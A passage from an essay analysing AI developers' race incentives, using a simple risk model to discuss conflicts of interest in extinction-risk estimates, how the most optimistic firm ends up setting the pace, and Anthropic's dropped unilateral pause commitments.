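Someone who values consumption as Jones's planner does with a γ of 2 would not accept a 20% risk to everyone's life for any amount of money. To an average American with those values, even unlimited wealth is worth no more than a 14% risk, and a rich executive has less to gain. Developers may care more about power and winning than about consumption. Profit is most dangerous when a developer believes the risk is small, because less profit is then needed to outweigh it. If the developer thinks that all the risks are a tenth of those in the example, it will build regardless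 of what its rival does once building alone brings profits worth 1.8 points.

Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion.

### Estimates from people with an interest

A developer's interest could distort its figures in either direction. A low estimate of the risk makes it easier to keep working and to reassure regulators, while a high one makes the product sound powerful and might persuade a government to adopt rules that hold back smaller competitors. After Amodei's September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning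 the race, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

These criticisms are a good reason not to let Amodei decide the pace. They are weaker evidence that he is exaggerating the danger, since a person can profit from a warning and also believe it. Coxon had less to gain, since by his account to Axios he left two months before he would have received his shares in the company. Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the people with the most money at stake were persuading themselves that the risk was low, we would expect senior employees to be less concerned. However, the pattern does fit the suspicion that warnings are good for business.

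Self-interest seems more likely to distort the comparison between companies. Hubinger has said that AI might kill everyone and has kept his job. He or anyone else would find it much harder to stay at a company after concluding that it raised the total risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. When worried people leave, the staff who remain are more likely to believe that their company helps, whether or not it does.

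A similar problem arises among companies even if everyone is honest. Suppose that five of them estimate the risk from building at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and that each has a V of 1.3, which gives a break-even risk of 23%. If they pooled their judgments, they would refuse to build, because their average estimate is 30%. But any company can build alone, and the two with estimates of 10% and 20% will. The most optimistic companies therefore make the decision, and their estimates are the most likely to be too low.

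In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says developers can lower the risk by building carefully, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He is right that the risk depends on what people do. But when someone decides whether to launch a particular system, it still carries whatever risk the precautions have failed to remove. His 25% was a forecast of the outcome, so it presumably already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make.

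He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is important, but he doesn't attach a number to it. Someone who thinks safety is possible could continue at a risk of 5% or 45%. Compton, by contrast, named a limit of about three in a million for the first nuclear test, and Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times higher. If developers published the risk at which they would stop, outsiders could compare it with their forecasts, and each company would know more about when the others would hold back.

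### Anthropic's commitments to pause

Anthropic once had commitments to pause that did not depend on what its competitors did, but it dropped them in February 2026. Berkowitz says the company has gone "back and forth" on the value of slowing down alone.

In the two-developer example, such a commitment is a promise to hold back even if the rival builds. If the rival is certain to build, keeping the promise raises the total risk from 22% to 25%, so a developer that cares only about safety would want to be released from it. Amodei gives similar reasons for not stopping in his essays. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a careful company at the front can draw others towards better practices. As evidence, he says that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic.

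But the promise also gave other companies one less competitor to fear, so dropping it gave them more reason to hurry. If keeping it had created even a one-in-five chance that the rival would hold back, the expected risk would have been 20.4%, below the 22% when both build. A conditional promise might have worked better than either keeping or dropping the original. Anthropic could have promised to stop whenever its main competitors verifiably did the same, and it would have lost nothing if they went ahead.

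When he resigned, Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan reported. He accused Anthropic's staff of knowing how dangerous the work is and racing ahead anyway.

A company can consistently warn about a technology while building it if its taking part makes everyone safer. To check whether Anthropic's does, we would have to compare this world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Amodei concedes part of the case against taking part, writing that the company has more influence when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the example, taking part lowered the risk of extinction by three points, so if Anthropic also sped up its rivals enough to add more than three, it would make extinction more likely. Amodei believes that his company's record supports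 the strategy, but we can't tell from a list of practices that others copied how much slower they would have moved without Anthropic.
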